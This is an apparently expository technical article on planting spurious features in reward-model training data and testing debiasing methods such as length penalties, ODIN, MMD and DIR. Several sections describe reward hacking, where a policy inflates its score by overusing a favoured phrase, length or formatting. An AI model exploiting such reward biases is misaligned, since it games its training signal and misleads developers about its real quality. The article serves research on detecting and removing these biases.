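# Testing reward model debiasing methods against planted biases

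## Reward models, their biases, and how a bias is planted

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write responses that score highly. The score only approximates the true reward, which is the quality the developers care about. Reward models often give higher scores for features that have little to do with quality, such as length, bold type, numbered lists or agreement with the user.

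Researchers have proposed many methods for removing these biases. These methods are hard to test on ordinary data because nobody knows how strong a bias was to begin with, or how much of it reflected real differences in quality. Longer answers, for example, are sometimes better. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a bias on purpose. They pick a feature unrelated to quality, tie it to the labels at a set rate, train a reward model with the debiasing method, and check whether the feature still raises the score.

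### Training on preference pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs. In each pair, a human or machine labeller has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers usually build the reward model by attaching a small reward head, typically one linear layer, to a language model that can already follow instructions. The head converts the language model's internal representation of the text into a score. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that this representation already encodes irrelevant signals, which the reward model may inherit and amplify.

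The usual loss function comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It puts the probability that the chosen response wins at σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −ln σ(r_c − r_r)

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the predicted probability is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step widens the difference, with a stronger effect on pairs that the model gets wrong.

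The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Comparisons therefore determine the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes. A fixed bonus for a feature also cancels when both responses have that feature, so a reward model learns the value of a phrase only from pairs in which only one response contains it.

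### How a policy uses the scores

Developers use the scores to improve the behaviour of a language model, called the policy. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the policy itself, in small steps, to make responses more likely when they score higher than a second network, the critic, predicted. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic and instead compares each response's score with those of other responses the policy wrote to the same prompt. Both methods usually include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a larger penalty coefficient, β, keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves it less freedom to increase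 its reward.

With a KL penalty the best possible policy has a known form, which Lamparth and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

In this formula, π_ref is the starting model, x is the prompt and y is the response. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores b points higher, it ends up exp(b/β) times as likely as the other. A small error in the reward can therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

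All these methods optimise the score, and reward hacking occurs when that optimisation makes the score and the true reward diverge. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts performance as poor, and hacking as having occurred, if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy it started from. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the term when the part of the score that comes from bias rises while true reward stays flat or falls.

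These definitions can give different results. For example, a policy might gain true reward for 200 steps, then lose half of that gain as it fills its answers with a favoured phrase. It is hacking according to the trend, but not according to the comparison with its base policy, which it still beats. The trend is more convenient for testing a planted bias because the experimenter can track the planted feature directly.

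### Natural bias and planted bias

A natural bias is a preference for an irrelevant feature that a reward model acquired without anyone planting it. Some natural biases have a visible source in the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) counted suspect features in the Skywork preference dataset and found some of them more often in the responses that people had chosen. Other natural biases are harder to explain or anticipate. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on Skywork data in which the chosen texts were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt), yet its scores rose with length, at a correlation of 0.53. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rewards that correlate with how typical a response is of one particular language model.

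It can be hard to establish that a feature is "irrelevant", as the definition requires. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed. Length seldom fully meets this condition, because more informative answers tend to be longer. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove in *RRM* that training data cannot always show whether a feature is irrelevant. In the extreme case where the feature and quality always vary together, the same labels could arise whether or not the feature influences the labeller. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, attribute the model's reliance on spurious features to the distribution the training pairs come from, so adding more pairs from that distribution does not remove it.

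A planted bias removes most of this uncertainty. The experimenter knows exactly what the feature is and can often find it with a simple string search. They also know the bias's strength because they set how often the feature appears in chosen and rejected responses. The feature is irrelevant to quality because they inserted it at random rather than based on anyone's judgement of the response.

An ideal debiased reward model would give a response the same score with and without the irrelevant feature, a property that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call counterfactual invariance. Planting a phrase also makes this property easier to check, because the version without the phrase is the text before the insertion. It is very hard to check for a natural feature such as length, since nobody can easily produce the 50-word version of a 100-word answer with everything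 else unchanged.

Whether a planted feature is irrelevant to answer quality still depends on how it is planted. Wang, Zhao and colleagues planted the words "Yes, you are right." in answers to prompts where the user had proposed the correct answer, so the phrase was at least true, though it would be false after a wrong suggestion. Planting a bias also leaves the dataset's natural biases in place, so the reward model has at least two kinds of bias, and the experimenter has measured only the planted one.

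### Ways to plant a bias

The simplest way to plant a bias is to insert a fixed phrase at the start of some responses, more often in chosen than in rejected ones. Besides the agreement phrase, experimenters have used the neutral opening "Sure, here is the response:", which Liu and colleagues added to a tenth of chosen responses and to no rejected ones. Experimenters have also planted biases toward formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took responses with bold type or lists, made copies without the formatting, and added the pairs to the training data with the formatted version always marked as chosen. Both texts in a pair have the same content, so only the format can account for the label.

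An experimenter can also plant a bias by filtering the data, without editing any text. In a separate experiment, Wang, Zhao and colleagues discarded restaurant reviews until every remaining positive review mentioned a given concept, such as food. Filtering keeps the language natural, but a concept is harder to define precisely than a fixed string.

Rewriting changes more of a response than insertion does. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite incorrect responses to be longer, to take the form of a list or to sound more positive, while keeping their mistakes. The results look much more like the biases that reward models have in practice. But the experimenter has to rely on the rewriting model to change only the style, and a longer version of a wrong answer may well contain new errors or new information, so the claim that the feature is irrelevant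 is only approximately true.

The remaining way skips the preference data and adds a term to the reward itself. Wang, Hao and colleagues had one language model grade each response and a second one detect a target feature, such as self-praise, and then trained a policy with GRPO on

biased score = clean score + w · (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

with w = 0.5 in the main experiments. (They write α for w, a letter that Li and colleagues use for something quite different.) The bias then has an exact size, and the clean score serves as a running estimate of true reward. What this design cannot test is whether a debiasing method stops a reward model from learning a bias, since no reward model learns anything in it. Nor does a bonus in the reward guarantee that the policy will find it: in two of their eight combinations of dataset and bias, no hacking appeared.

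### Contamination, placement and the accuracy gap

Li and colleagues use two numbers to describe how they plant a phrase. The contamination rate γ is the share of training pairs into which they insert the phrase. The placement rate α is the probability that the chosen response in those pairs contains it; the rejected response contains it with probability 1 − α. When α is 50 percent, the phrase is equally likely to appear in either response, so it does not predict which was chosen. Above 50 percent it appears more often in the chosen response, and below 50 percent more often in the rejected one. They tested γ at 20, 40 and 80 percent and α at 30, 50 and 70 percent.

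To measure the result, the experimenter scores one set of evaluation pairs twice, once without the feature (the clean test) and once with the feature added to the rejected response (the adversarial test). In the adversarial test, a learned preference for the feature raises the score of the wrong response. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, and the accuracy gap is adversarial accuracy minus clean accuracy. If a model gets 860 of 1,000 pairs right in the clean test and 790 in the adversarial test, the gap is −7 percentage points. A model that ignores the feature has a gap of zero, and a model that has learned to penalise it has a positive gap.

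The gap depends on both the size of the bias and the model's clean margins. In the pair with scores 1.2 and 0.4, a bonus of 0.5 for the phrase raises the rejected response to 0.9 and the model still picks correctly, but a bonus of 1 raises it to 1.4 and the model picks the wrong response. A bonus flips only pairs whose clean margin is smaller than the bonus, so a model that separates most pairs by a wide margin can have a considerable bias and a small gap.

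Other designs measure slightly different things. Yang and colleagues add the phrase to chosen and rejected test responses alike, each with probability 0.3. If the draws are independent, only the rejected response has the phrase in 21 percent of pairs, and only the chosen response has it in another 21 percent. The test is milder because a bonus for the phrase helps the model choose correctly in that second group. Zhang and colleagues compare two responses that are identical except for format, so an unbiased model should prefer the formatted one half the time.

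To test selection, Liu and colleagues insert the phrase into a given share of a policy's responses and count how often best-of-n picks a response that contains it. If 5 percent of responses contain the phrase, a reward model unaffected by it would pick one of them 5 percent of the time at any n. A model that always scored responses with the phrase highest would pick one 34 percent of the time at n = 8 and 96 percent at n = 64, because a larger sample is more likely to include one.

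### How large a bonus the data teach

An experimenter can calculate the strength of a planted bias before any training. Suppose the experimenter inserts a phrase into the chosen response with probability 0.8 and, independently, into the rejected response with probability 0.2, the rates Yang and colleagues used. Let b be the bonus a reward model gives the phrase.

| Where the phrase appears | Probability | Effect on the score difference |
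|---|---|---|
| Chosen response only | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | adds b |
| Rejected response only | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | subtracts b |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | none, b cancels |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | none |

Suppose for a moment that the responses are otherwise equal. The part of the expected loss that depends on b is then

0.64 · ln(1 + e^(−b)) + 0.04 · ln(1 + e^b)

and it is smallest where e^b = 0.64/0.04 = 16. The best-fitting bonus is ln 16, about 2.77. With that bonus the model predicts that the response with the phrase wins 16 times out of 17, which is exactly how often it does win among pairs where only one response has the phrase.

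Real responses also differ in quality, but the answer stays the same if the placement of the phrase is independent of quality given the label. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds from the content by the odds from the phrase. Scores are log odds, so this multiplication adds ln 16 to the score of the response with the phrase. If the content alone favours response A over response B by two to one, and only B has the phrase, the odds become eight to one in favour of B.

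The bonus of ln 16 depends on the independence condition. Moya and colleagues distinguish two ways an irrelevant feature can gain weight under a logistic loss: it can predict the winner directly, or it can correlate with features that do. If the phrase had appeared in chosen responses mainly where they were already clearly better, those pairs would have had little effect on the fit, and with the quality scores held fixed, the best-fitting bonus would have been below ln 16.

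A bonus of 2.77 has a large effect on a policy. By the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, it multiplies the odds of the phrase by 16 when β = 1 and by 256 when β = 0.5. If the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the score, a policy that began by using it in 1 percent of its responses would end up using it in about 14 percent when β = 1 and about 72 percent when β = 0.5.

The best-fitting bonus does not depend on γ, the share of contaminated pairs. The phrase is in the chosen response alone in 0.64γ of all pairs and in the rejected response alone in 0.04γ, so γ cancels in the ratio and the bonus is always ln 16. A higher γ does provide more pairs from which to learn the bonus. Among 10,000 pairs, γ = 0.2 gives about 1,280 pairs that favor the phrase and 80 that go against it, while γ = 0.8 gives 5,120 and 320. The larger sample halves the statistical error, from roughly 0.12 to 0.06. A short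 training run will also get closer to the best-fitting value when more of its steps involve the phrase, so a measured bias may well grow with γ even though the best-fitting value stays the same.

This holds only if uncontaminated pairs never contain the phrase. Suppose that 2 percent of them naturally contain it in the chosen response alone, and another 2 percent in the rejected response alone. The ratio then falls to 6 at γ = 0.2, for a bonus of 1.79, and to about 14 at γ = 0.8, for a bonus of 2.66. An odd opening phrase hardly ever occurs naturally, but lists and bold type are common, so an experimenter who plants them has to remove the natural cases first or count them.

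How the draws are made matters just as much. Li and colleagues' description of α fits both independent draws and a design in which exactly one response of each contaminated pair gets the phrase. In the second case, the ratio is α/(1 − α) rather than its square, so the bonus is half as large (ln 4, about 1.39, at α = 0.8). Two experiments with the same γ and α can therefore plant biases of quite different strength.

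If the phrase never appears in a rejected response, as in the designs of Liu and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, no bonus fits best, because a larger one always lowers the loss. The bias therefore grows until training stops, and its size depends heavily on the amount of planted data. Zhang and colleagues' reward model preferred bold text in 61 percent of matched pairs when 0.14 percent of extra data carried the bias, and in 88 percent when the share was 0.70 percent.

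## Methods that are told which feature to remove

The methods in this section try to remove the bonus a reward model gives for an irrelevant feature. Each needs some information about that feature in advance, such as a measurement for every response, a label, a set of contrasting examples, or at least a hint about the kind of signal to expect. Some methods correct the scores of a trained reward model, while others change the training.

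Most of these methods were first developed to correct length bias, because length is easy to measure and reward models rely on it heavily. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) describes PPO runs in which the reward depended only on length. According to *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), even that reward reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary reward models.

### Subtracting a length penalty

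The simplest remedy, which also goes back to *A Long Way to Go*, subtracts an amount proportional to the length L(y) of the response:

corrected score = r(x, y) − k · L(y)

The reward model itself does not change. The formula assumes that each additional word or character adds the same undeserved amount to the reward, regardless of the prompt or how long the response already is.

The corrected score has no linear correlation with length when the constant k equals the slope of the best-fitting line of reward on length. This slope is ρ · s_r/s_L, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between reward and length (a measure of how closely they follow a straight line), and s_r and s_L are their standard deviations. If a reward model has ρ = 0.5 and s_r = 2, and the lengths of the responses it scores have a standard deviation of 500 characters, k should be 0.002 per character. For a second model with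 the same correlation but s_r = 0.5, k should be 0.0005. Setting k to 0.001 for both would remove half of the first model's bias and give the second a bias toward short responses.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) add that the slope changes during reinforcement learning because the policy starts to write different responses. The original penalty used the standard deviation of the reward as its coefficient, and they replaced that coefficient with a tunable constant. Huang and colleagues tried 0.001 per character, a value from earlier work, on eight reward models with a length bias. It had no effect on one and made another worse, which they attributed to differences in reward scale. The constant's effect also depends on how much response lengths differ. About 60 percent of the response pairs in one of their benchmarks differed by less than 600 characters, against under 40 percent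 in another, so the same constant had a larger effect in the second.

A length penalty also lowers the reward for useful words. Lamparth and colleagues cite work on reasoning models in which an always-on length penalty led to reward hacking of its own, as the policy's reasoning collapsed.

### Estimating the bias from the scores

Huang and colleagues avoid choosing k by estimating the bias from responses that the reward model has already scored. They suppose that the score is the sum of two parts,

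r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + bias(c)

where c is any feature that a program can measure, such as the number of characters, and r* is the score the model would give without the bias. For two responses with lengths c₁ and c₂, they estimate the difference in bias as the average score of responses near length c₁ minus the average score of responses near length c₂. They subtract this from the difference between the two scores.

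Suppose response A has 1,200 characters and scores 2.0, while response B has 400 characters and scores 1.7. Responses of about 1,200 characters average 1.1, and those of about 400 characters average 0.5. Based on length alone, A would lead by 0.6, but it leads by only 0.3, so B wins by 0.3 after calibration.

Choosing a window of nearby lengths is hard because a narrow window contains too few responses and a wide one blurs the shape of the bias. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer locally weighted regression. At each length, the procedure fits a straight line to a set fraction of the data, giving closer points more weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on points far from the line. The slope can change from one length to the next, so the combined fit can follow a curve. The procedure needs no preference labels or training, and it processes 300,000 responses in about 30 seconds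 on a single processor. It also works for other counts, and Huang and colleagues applied it to the number of headings, lists and bold strings.

The estimate is right only under three assumptions. The scored responses must cover the range of the feature densely enough, the bias must change slowly as the feature changes, and true quality must not, on average, vary with the feature at all. The third assumption is much stronger than the other two. If longer answers in the sample really are better by 0.2 points, the calibration removes those 0.2 points along with the bias.

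The assumption that responses with and without the feature deserve the same average score fails on the training data of a typical planted-bias experiment. Suppose chosen responses deserve a score of 1 on average and rejected ones 0, and the experimenter has put a phrase into 80 percent of the chosen responses and 20 percent of the rejected ones. Responses with the phrase then deserve 0.8 on average, because four fifths of them are chosen, and responses without it deserve 0.2. If the reward model gives the phrase a bonus b, its average scores for the two groups differ by b + 0.6. Calibration on these data would subtract the whole difference and leave the phrase with a penalty of 0.6. An experimenter can avoid this error by calibrating on new responses in which the phrase appears at random.

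### A second model that absorbs the bias

Corrections after the fact leave the reward model unchanged. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tried to stop it from learning the bias by using a product of experts. In this older technique, several models each assign a probability to every possible answer, and the joint prediction is the product of those probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Shen and colleagues trained two such models together on the same preference pairs. The main expert is a reward model with 7 billion parameters, and the bias expert, with 560 million, is meant to capture the length signal. The policy is later trained on the main expert's scores alone.

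For a preference pair, let m be the main expert's score difference between the chosen and the rejected response, and d the bias expert's. Multiplying the two probabilities and rescaling amounts to adding the differences:

joint probability that the chosen response wins = σ(m + d)

The loss is −ln σ(m + d), and its gradient with respect to m has size 1 − σ(m + d). The larger the gradient, the more strongly a pair trains the main expert to widen its score difference. Suppose the main expert scores both responses equally, so m = 0. Without a bias expert, the gradient has size 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. If the bias expert gives the right label a probability of 0.9, then σ(d) = 0.9 and the gradient shrinks to 0.1. If the bias expert gives the right label a probability of only 0.1, the gradient grows to 0.9. The main expert therefore learns little from pairs where length already predicts the right label and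 a lot from pairs where length predicts the wrong one.

The same arithmetic applies to a planted phrase. If the phrase appears in 80 percent of chosen and 20 percent of rejected responses, the best-fitting bonus is ln 16. Once the bias expert has learned that full bonus, the gradient at m = 0 is 1/17 in the 64 percent of pairs where only the chosen response has the phrase, and 16/17 in the opposite direction in the 4 percent where only the rejected response has it. Multiplying each gradient by its share of pairs gives about 0.038 in both cases, so the two cancel and the main expert gets no net gradient toward a bonus for the phrase.

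But nothing in the loss makes the bias expert learn it, because the loss depends only on the total of the two experts' outputs. A bonus of ln 16 in the main expert and none in the bias expert fits the labels as well as any other split. Shen and colleagues rely on differences in training to get the split they want. Small models with high learning rates tend to learn simple patterns first, so they recommend a learning rate for the bias expert about three times that of the main expert (in their main runs it was 1.6 times). They also add random noise to the vectors that represent each token in the bias expert's input, which damages the meaning of the text but leaves its length intact.

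The bias expert never receives the length itself, so this method gets the least information of any in this section. It is also hard to tell what the bias expert has learned. Shen and colleagues compared model sizes from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and the bias expert's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the main expert's, reaching 66.7 percent at the largest size. Always picking the longer response would probably be less accurate than that. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that the chosen response was longer in 58 percent of pairs in a test split of the same Anthropic data. So the larger bias experts, at least, seem to have learned some genuine signs of quality, which the main expert was then under less training pressure to learn.

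### Two heads on one model

Chen and colleagues settle the division by supplying the length of every response. Their method, ODIN, uses one language model with two linear heads, which produce a quality score q and a length score l from the same internal representation. The ranking loss is the usual one applied to the sum of the two:

ranking loss = −ln σ((q_c + l_c) − (q_r + l_r))

Up to this point ODIN has the same problem as the product of experts, since any division between the heads gives the same loss. Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a model cannot separate such factors without supervision or built-in assumptions, and so they supervise one of the two heads. An additional loss uses the correlation of each head with length across a training batch:

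length loss = |ρ(q, L)| − ρ(l, L)

It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a correlation of 1 with length. A third loss, |w_q · w_l|, pushes the weight vectors of the two heads to be orthogonal. A model could bring ρ(q, L) and the third loss to zero by setting all the quality weights to zero, so Chen and colleagues normalise both weight vectors. After training, they discard the length head and use only q as the reward.

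The length head is not used after training, but it affects what the quality head learns. If a single head were trained with a correlation penalty, using length would improve its fit to the labels but increase the penalty. A second head can account for the part of the labels that length predicts, so the quality head's fit improves less from using length, for the same reason as the main expert's in a product of experts. The orthogonality loss is a limited safeguard, because two heads with orthogonal weights can still produce correlated scores if the features they read tend to occur together.

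Chen and colleagues compute the length loss separately for chosen and rejected responses, which avoids the error that calibration introduces on planted data. Among the chosen responses alone, a phrase inserted at random is unrelated to quality, so a head that ignores the phrase passes the correlation test.

The length loss assumes that the bias is linear and positive. A perfect correlation makes l a linear function of length, so the length head can absorb only a linear bias. Because the correlation must also be positive, the head cannot absorb a preference for shorter responses, or a bias against a phrase that an experimenter plants mostly in rejected responses. Only the penalty on q counters these biases.

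Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN to bold type and lists, with the number of bold words or list items in place of length. (They left out the orthogonality loss.) Every response has a length, but bold type appears in fewer than 2 percent of responses in some datasets, and this makes the correlation unstable. In a batch of 128 responses with a rate of 1 percent, there is a 28 percent chance that none contains bold type, in which case the correlation is undefined. There is a 36 percent chance that exactly one does. For a batch of n responses in which only response i has the feature, the correlation reduces to

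ρ = (q_i − average q) / (s_q · √(n − 1))

where s_q is the standard deviation of the scores. Making this zero means giving that one response the average score of the batch, however good or bad it is. The loss then teaches the model to ignore quality in exactly the responses that have bold type. Zhang and colleagues' solution was to group the pairs that contain the pattern and to skip the correlation loss wherever no response has it. This kept most of the debiasing effect and cost much less accuracy than the original version.

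Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two-head separation lowered the reward's correlation with length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Bu and colleagues' own method, ALBM, adds a component that adjusts the reward according to the prompt.

### Zero correlation with a bias still present

The length penalty and ODIN both aim for zero linear correlation between reward and length, but a reward can depend strongly on length even when that correlation is zero. For example, if responses have 100, 200 or 300 tokens equally often, and the reward model adds a bonus of 1 only to those with 200 tokens, the bonus rises and then falls by the same amount as length increases, so its correlation with length is exactly zero. A policy trained with a KL penalty at β = 1 would still end up writing 200-token responses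 about 2.7 times as often as either of the other lengths.

Real length biases do seem to be nonlinear. Zhao and colleagues fitted the relation between length and reward in an ordinary reward model and found that reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or, in some cases, fell slightly. Subtracting a straight line corrects such a curve badly. Suppose the bonus climbs from 0 to 2 over the first 100 tokens and then stays at 2, and that lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 300 tokens. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.52 per 100 tokens. After subtracting it, a 100-token response keeps a bonus of 1.48, while a 300-token response keeps only 0.44. The remaining bonus is uncorrelated with length, but it makes the reward model favour responses of about 100 tokens.

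Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, learns the curve and then removes it. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire the bias. Next they train a small network that sees only the length of a response, encoded as 32 numbers, and outputs a prediction f(L). Its training maximises the correlation between f(L) and the reward. In the last stage they continue to train the reward model on the usual ranking loss plus

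|ρ(r, f(L))|

so that its scores stop following the learned curve. The reward model and the small network take turns, eight steps each, because the curve changes as the reward model does. Only the reward model is kept for use.

The formula still contains a linear correlation, but f can take any shape. If f is the best possible predictor, its correlation with the reward is zero only when responses of every length have the same average reward. This is a stricter condition than zero correlation with length itself. Zhao and colleagues classify Huang and colleagues' method as assuming a linear relation, which seems a little unfair, since lines fitted separately at each length can also trace a curve. The larger difference is that FiMi-RM changes the reward model, while calibration changes only its scores. Both remove every average difference between lengths, whether or not it is justified, and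 Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer more detailed answers.

A planted phrase is either present or absent, and a straight line always fits two points. A test with a planted phrase therefore cannot show whether a method handles a curved bias.

### Matching whole distributions

A reward model can still be biased toward a feature, even a single phrase, when responses with and without it have the same average score. Suppose responses without the phrase score +0.5 or −0.5, and responses with it score +2 or −2, with equal probability in each case. Both groups average zero, so the phrase has no correlation with the score. But if half of a policy's responses contain the phrase, best-of-n with n = 8 will pick one of them about 90 percent of the time, because only they can score +2.

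Wang, Zhao and colleagues address this with a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two whole distributions. Let u and u′ be scores drawn from one group, v and v′ scores drawn from another, and K a function that is large when two numbers are close together. Then

MMD² = E[K(u, u′)] + E[K(v, v′)] − 2 · E[K(u, v)]

The result is zero if scores from different groups are, on average, as similar as scores from the same group. With a suitable K, such as a Gaussian curve, this happens only if the two distributions are identical in average, spread and shape.

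For a phrase, the two groups are the responses with it and those without. A quantity such as length has too many values for this, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues sort the responses into M bins and add up the discrepancies over all pairs of bins:

total loss = ranking loss + λ · (sum of MMD over pairs of bins)

The developer chooses the weight λ according to how much accuracy on the labels they are willing to give up. The method needs the feature's value for each response during training, but not when the reward model is used. It assumes no particular shape for the bias, though it ignores differences within a bin. More bins give a finer correction but leave fewer responses in each. Wang, Zhao and colleagues merged similar demographic terms into 60 bins, which still leaves 1,770 pairs of bins to compare.

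Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty. The unconditional version pools all responses, while the conditional version compares chosen responses only with chosen ones and rejected only with rejected. If the planted phrase appears mostly in chosen responses, then responses with the phrase are better on average. An ideal reward model that ignores the phrase will therefore give different score distributions to responses with and without it, and the unconditional version will penalize the model for this difference. Within the chosen responses alone, the phrase is unrelated to quality, so the ideal model incurs no penalty. The results of their planted-phrase experiment are consistent with this reasoning, since the conditional version removed far more of the bias.

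As they point out, matching distributions is a weaker condition than counterfactual invariance, which is their real aim. Suppose half the responses score +0.5 and half −0.5, and inserting the phrase flips the sign of every score. The distributions with and without the phrase are identical, so the penalty is zero even though every score has changed. Such a perfect reversal is unlikely in practice, but a milder case is plausible, in which the phrase raises scores on some prompts and lowers them on others.

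Li and colleagues object that the MMD penalty is too restrictive and may give responses of different quality the same score. This concern applies when quality differs between bins. If the longest responses in a dataset really are the best ones, the penalty pulls their scores down to the level of the rest. Li and colleagues also describe the penalty as matching the scores of chosen and rejected responses, which would ruin the reward model, but neither version does that.

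### Mutual information with a bias label

Li and colleagues' alternative, DIR (debiasing via information optimization for reward models), assigns a bias label to each pair of responses. For length, the label records whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, because predicting exact token counts from the model's internal representation proved too hard. For a planted phrase, the label records whether the phrase is present.

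The quantity that DIR tries to reduce is the mutual information between the bias label and the reward model's prediction. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent, so it registers curved relations as well as straight ones. It is also hard to compute for the high-dimensional vectors inside a language model. Li and colleagues minimise an upper bound instead. They take the model's last internal vectors for the two responses, subtract one from the other to get a difference Δh, and train a small two-layer classifier to predict the bias label from Δh. If the classifier gives label z the probability p(z | Δh), the bound is

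bound = average of ln p(z | Δh) over true pairings − average of ln p(z | Δh) over shuffled pairings

In the shuffled pairings, each Δh is paired with bias labels from other pairs in the batch. If Δh contains no information about the label, the classifier does equally well on true and shuffled pairings, and the bound is zero. Now suppose the two labels are equally common, and the classifier always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9 and is right 90 percent of the time. The average log-probability is then −0.33 on true pairings and −1.20 on shuffled ones, so the bound is 0.88. The actual mutual information is only 0.37, so the bound overstates the leak, but reducing the bound to zero still removes the leak.

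Training alternates between updating the classifier to improve its predictions and then updating the reward model to lower the ranking loss plus λ times the bound. The order is important because the bound is reliable only if the classifier is good. A classifier that lags behind the reward model would fail to detect the label even if Δh still contained information about it. Li and colleagues give the classifier a learning rate 500 times that of the reward model, which should help it keep up, and discard it after training.

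Because Δh always runs from the chosen response to the rejected one, the classifier only compares pairs with the same outcome. DIR therefore has the same advantage on planted data as the conditional MMD penalty. It is stricter than that penalty because its bound applies to the internal representation and not just to the score, so it also removes information about the feature that the score would never have used.

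Li and colleagues present DIR as a method for non-linear biases, in contrast to ODIN and its relatives. DIR does handle non-linear relations between the representation and the label, but its label for length is coarse, treating a response that is 10 tokens longer the same as one that is 500 tokens longer. In the earlier example, the reward model favours 200 tokens over both 100 and 300. When a 200-token response beats a 100-token one, the chosen response is longer, and when it beats a 300-token one, the chosen response is shorter. The undeserved bonus is 1 in both cases, so it does not help predict the label, and DIR's training does not push the reward model to remove it.

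### Removing a direction from a trained model

The methods that change training are of little use to someone who has downloaded a finished reward model. *One Bias After Another* proposes a correction inside such a model that needs no retraining. The correction is based on the idea that language models represent many concepts as directions in the space of their internal vectors.

The first step is to write two sets of examples that differ in the unwanted feature. For length, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues used correct answers to school mathematics questions in a concise version (171 words on average) and a verbose one (477 words). For expressions of uncertainty, they compared a plain answer with the same answer after an opening that admits to not being entirely sure. They recorded the last internal vector h for each example, just before the reward head, and took the difference between the two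 averages as the direction of the bias:

p = (average h with the feature − average h without it), scaled to length 1

For every new response, they then remove the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

If the reward head is a single linear layer with weights w, the new score is

r_new = r − (w · p)(p · h)

This has the same form as the length penalty, but it replaces the measured length with p · h, the model's internal measure of how verbose the text is, and the hand-picked constant with w · p, the weight the reward head gives that measure. The scale and sign are therefore automatically right for each model. The sign matters because several recent reward models penalise verbose answers, apparently as a result of earlier efforts to remove length bias, and a fixed length penalty would make them worse.

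The correction makes the average scores of the two sets exactly equal on the examples used to build the direction. To avoid subtracting a shared component twice when removing several biases, the researchers first make the directions orthogonal. A strength setting can scale the subtraction. The researchers needed it only for statements of confidence, where full removal also destroyed useful information in some models.

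Removing a single direction assumes that it holds most of the bias and little else. In the reported measurements, this was roughly true for length, uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. It was not true for agreement with the user, where lowering the reward for endorsing wrong suggestions also lowered the reward for endorsing right ones. Sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models was also classed as resistant to removal. A planted agreement phrase may be much easier to remove than agreement itself, since an experimenter can produce matched examples with and without the phrase and the model can recognise it from a few fixed words.

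*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects a finished model as it scores responses, but starts from features that a program can count: the number of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the overlap in wording between texts. Counting means the method doesn't need contrasting examples, but it only works for features that leave a visible trace in the text, and someone still has to think of each feature first.

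## Methods that are not told: ensembles, bottlenecks and factored representations

Nobody can list in advance every feature that a reward model might wrongly favour. The methods in this section need no such list. The developer supplies only preference pairs, and each method relies on a general assumption about how errors differ from real signs of quality. A planted bias is a hard case for these assumptions because the planted feature and quality both predict the labels.

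### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. Members that make different mistakes can correct one another. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r_k into one reward:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

worst case = the smallest of r₁, …, r_k

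variance-penalised = mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The worst-case rule protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overestimate the response. The variance penalty lowers the reward wherever the members disagree.

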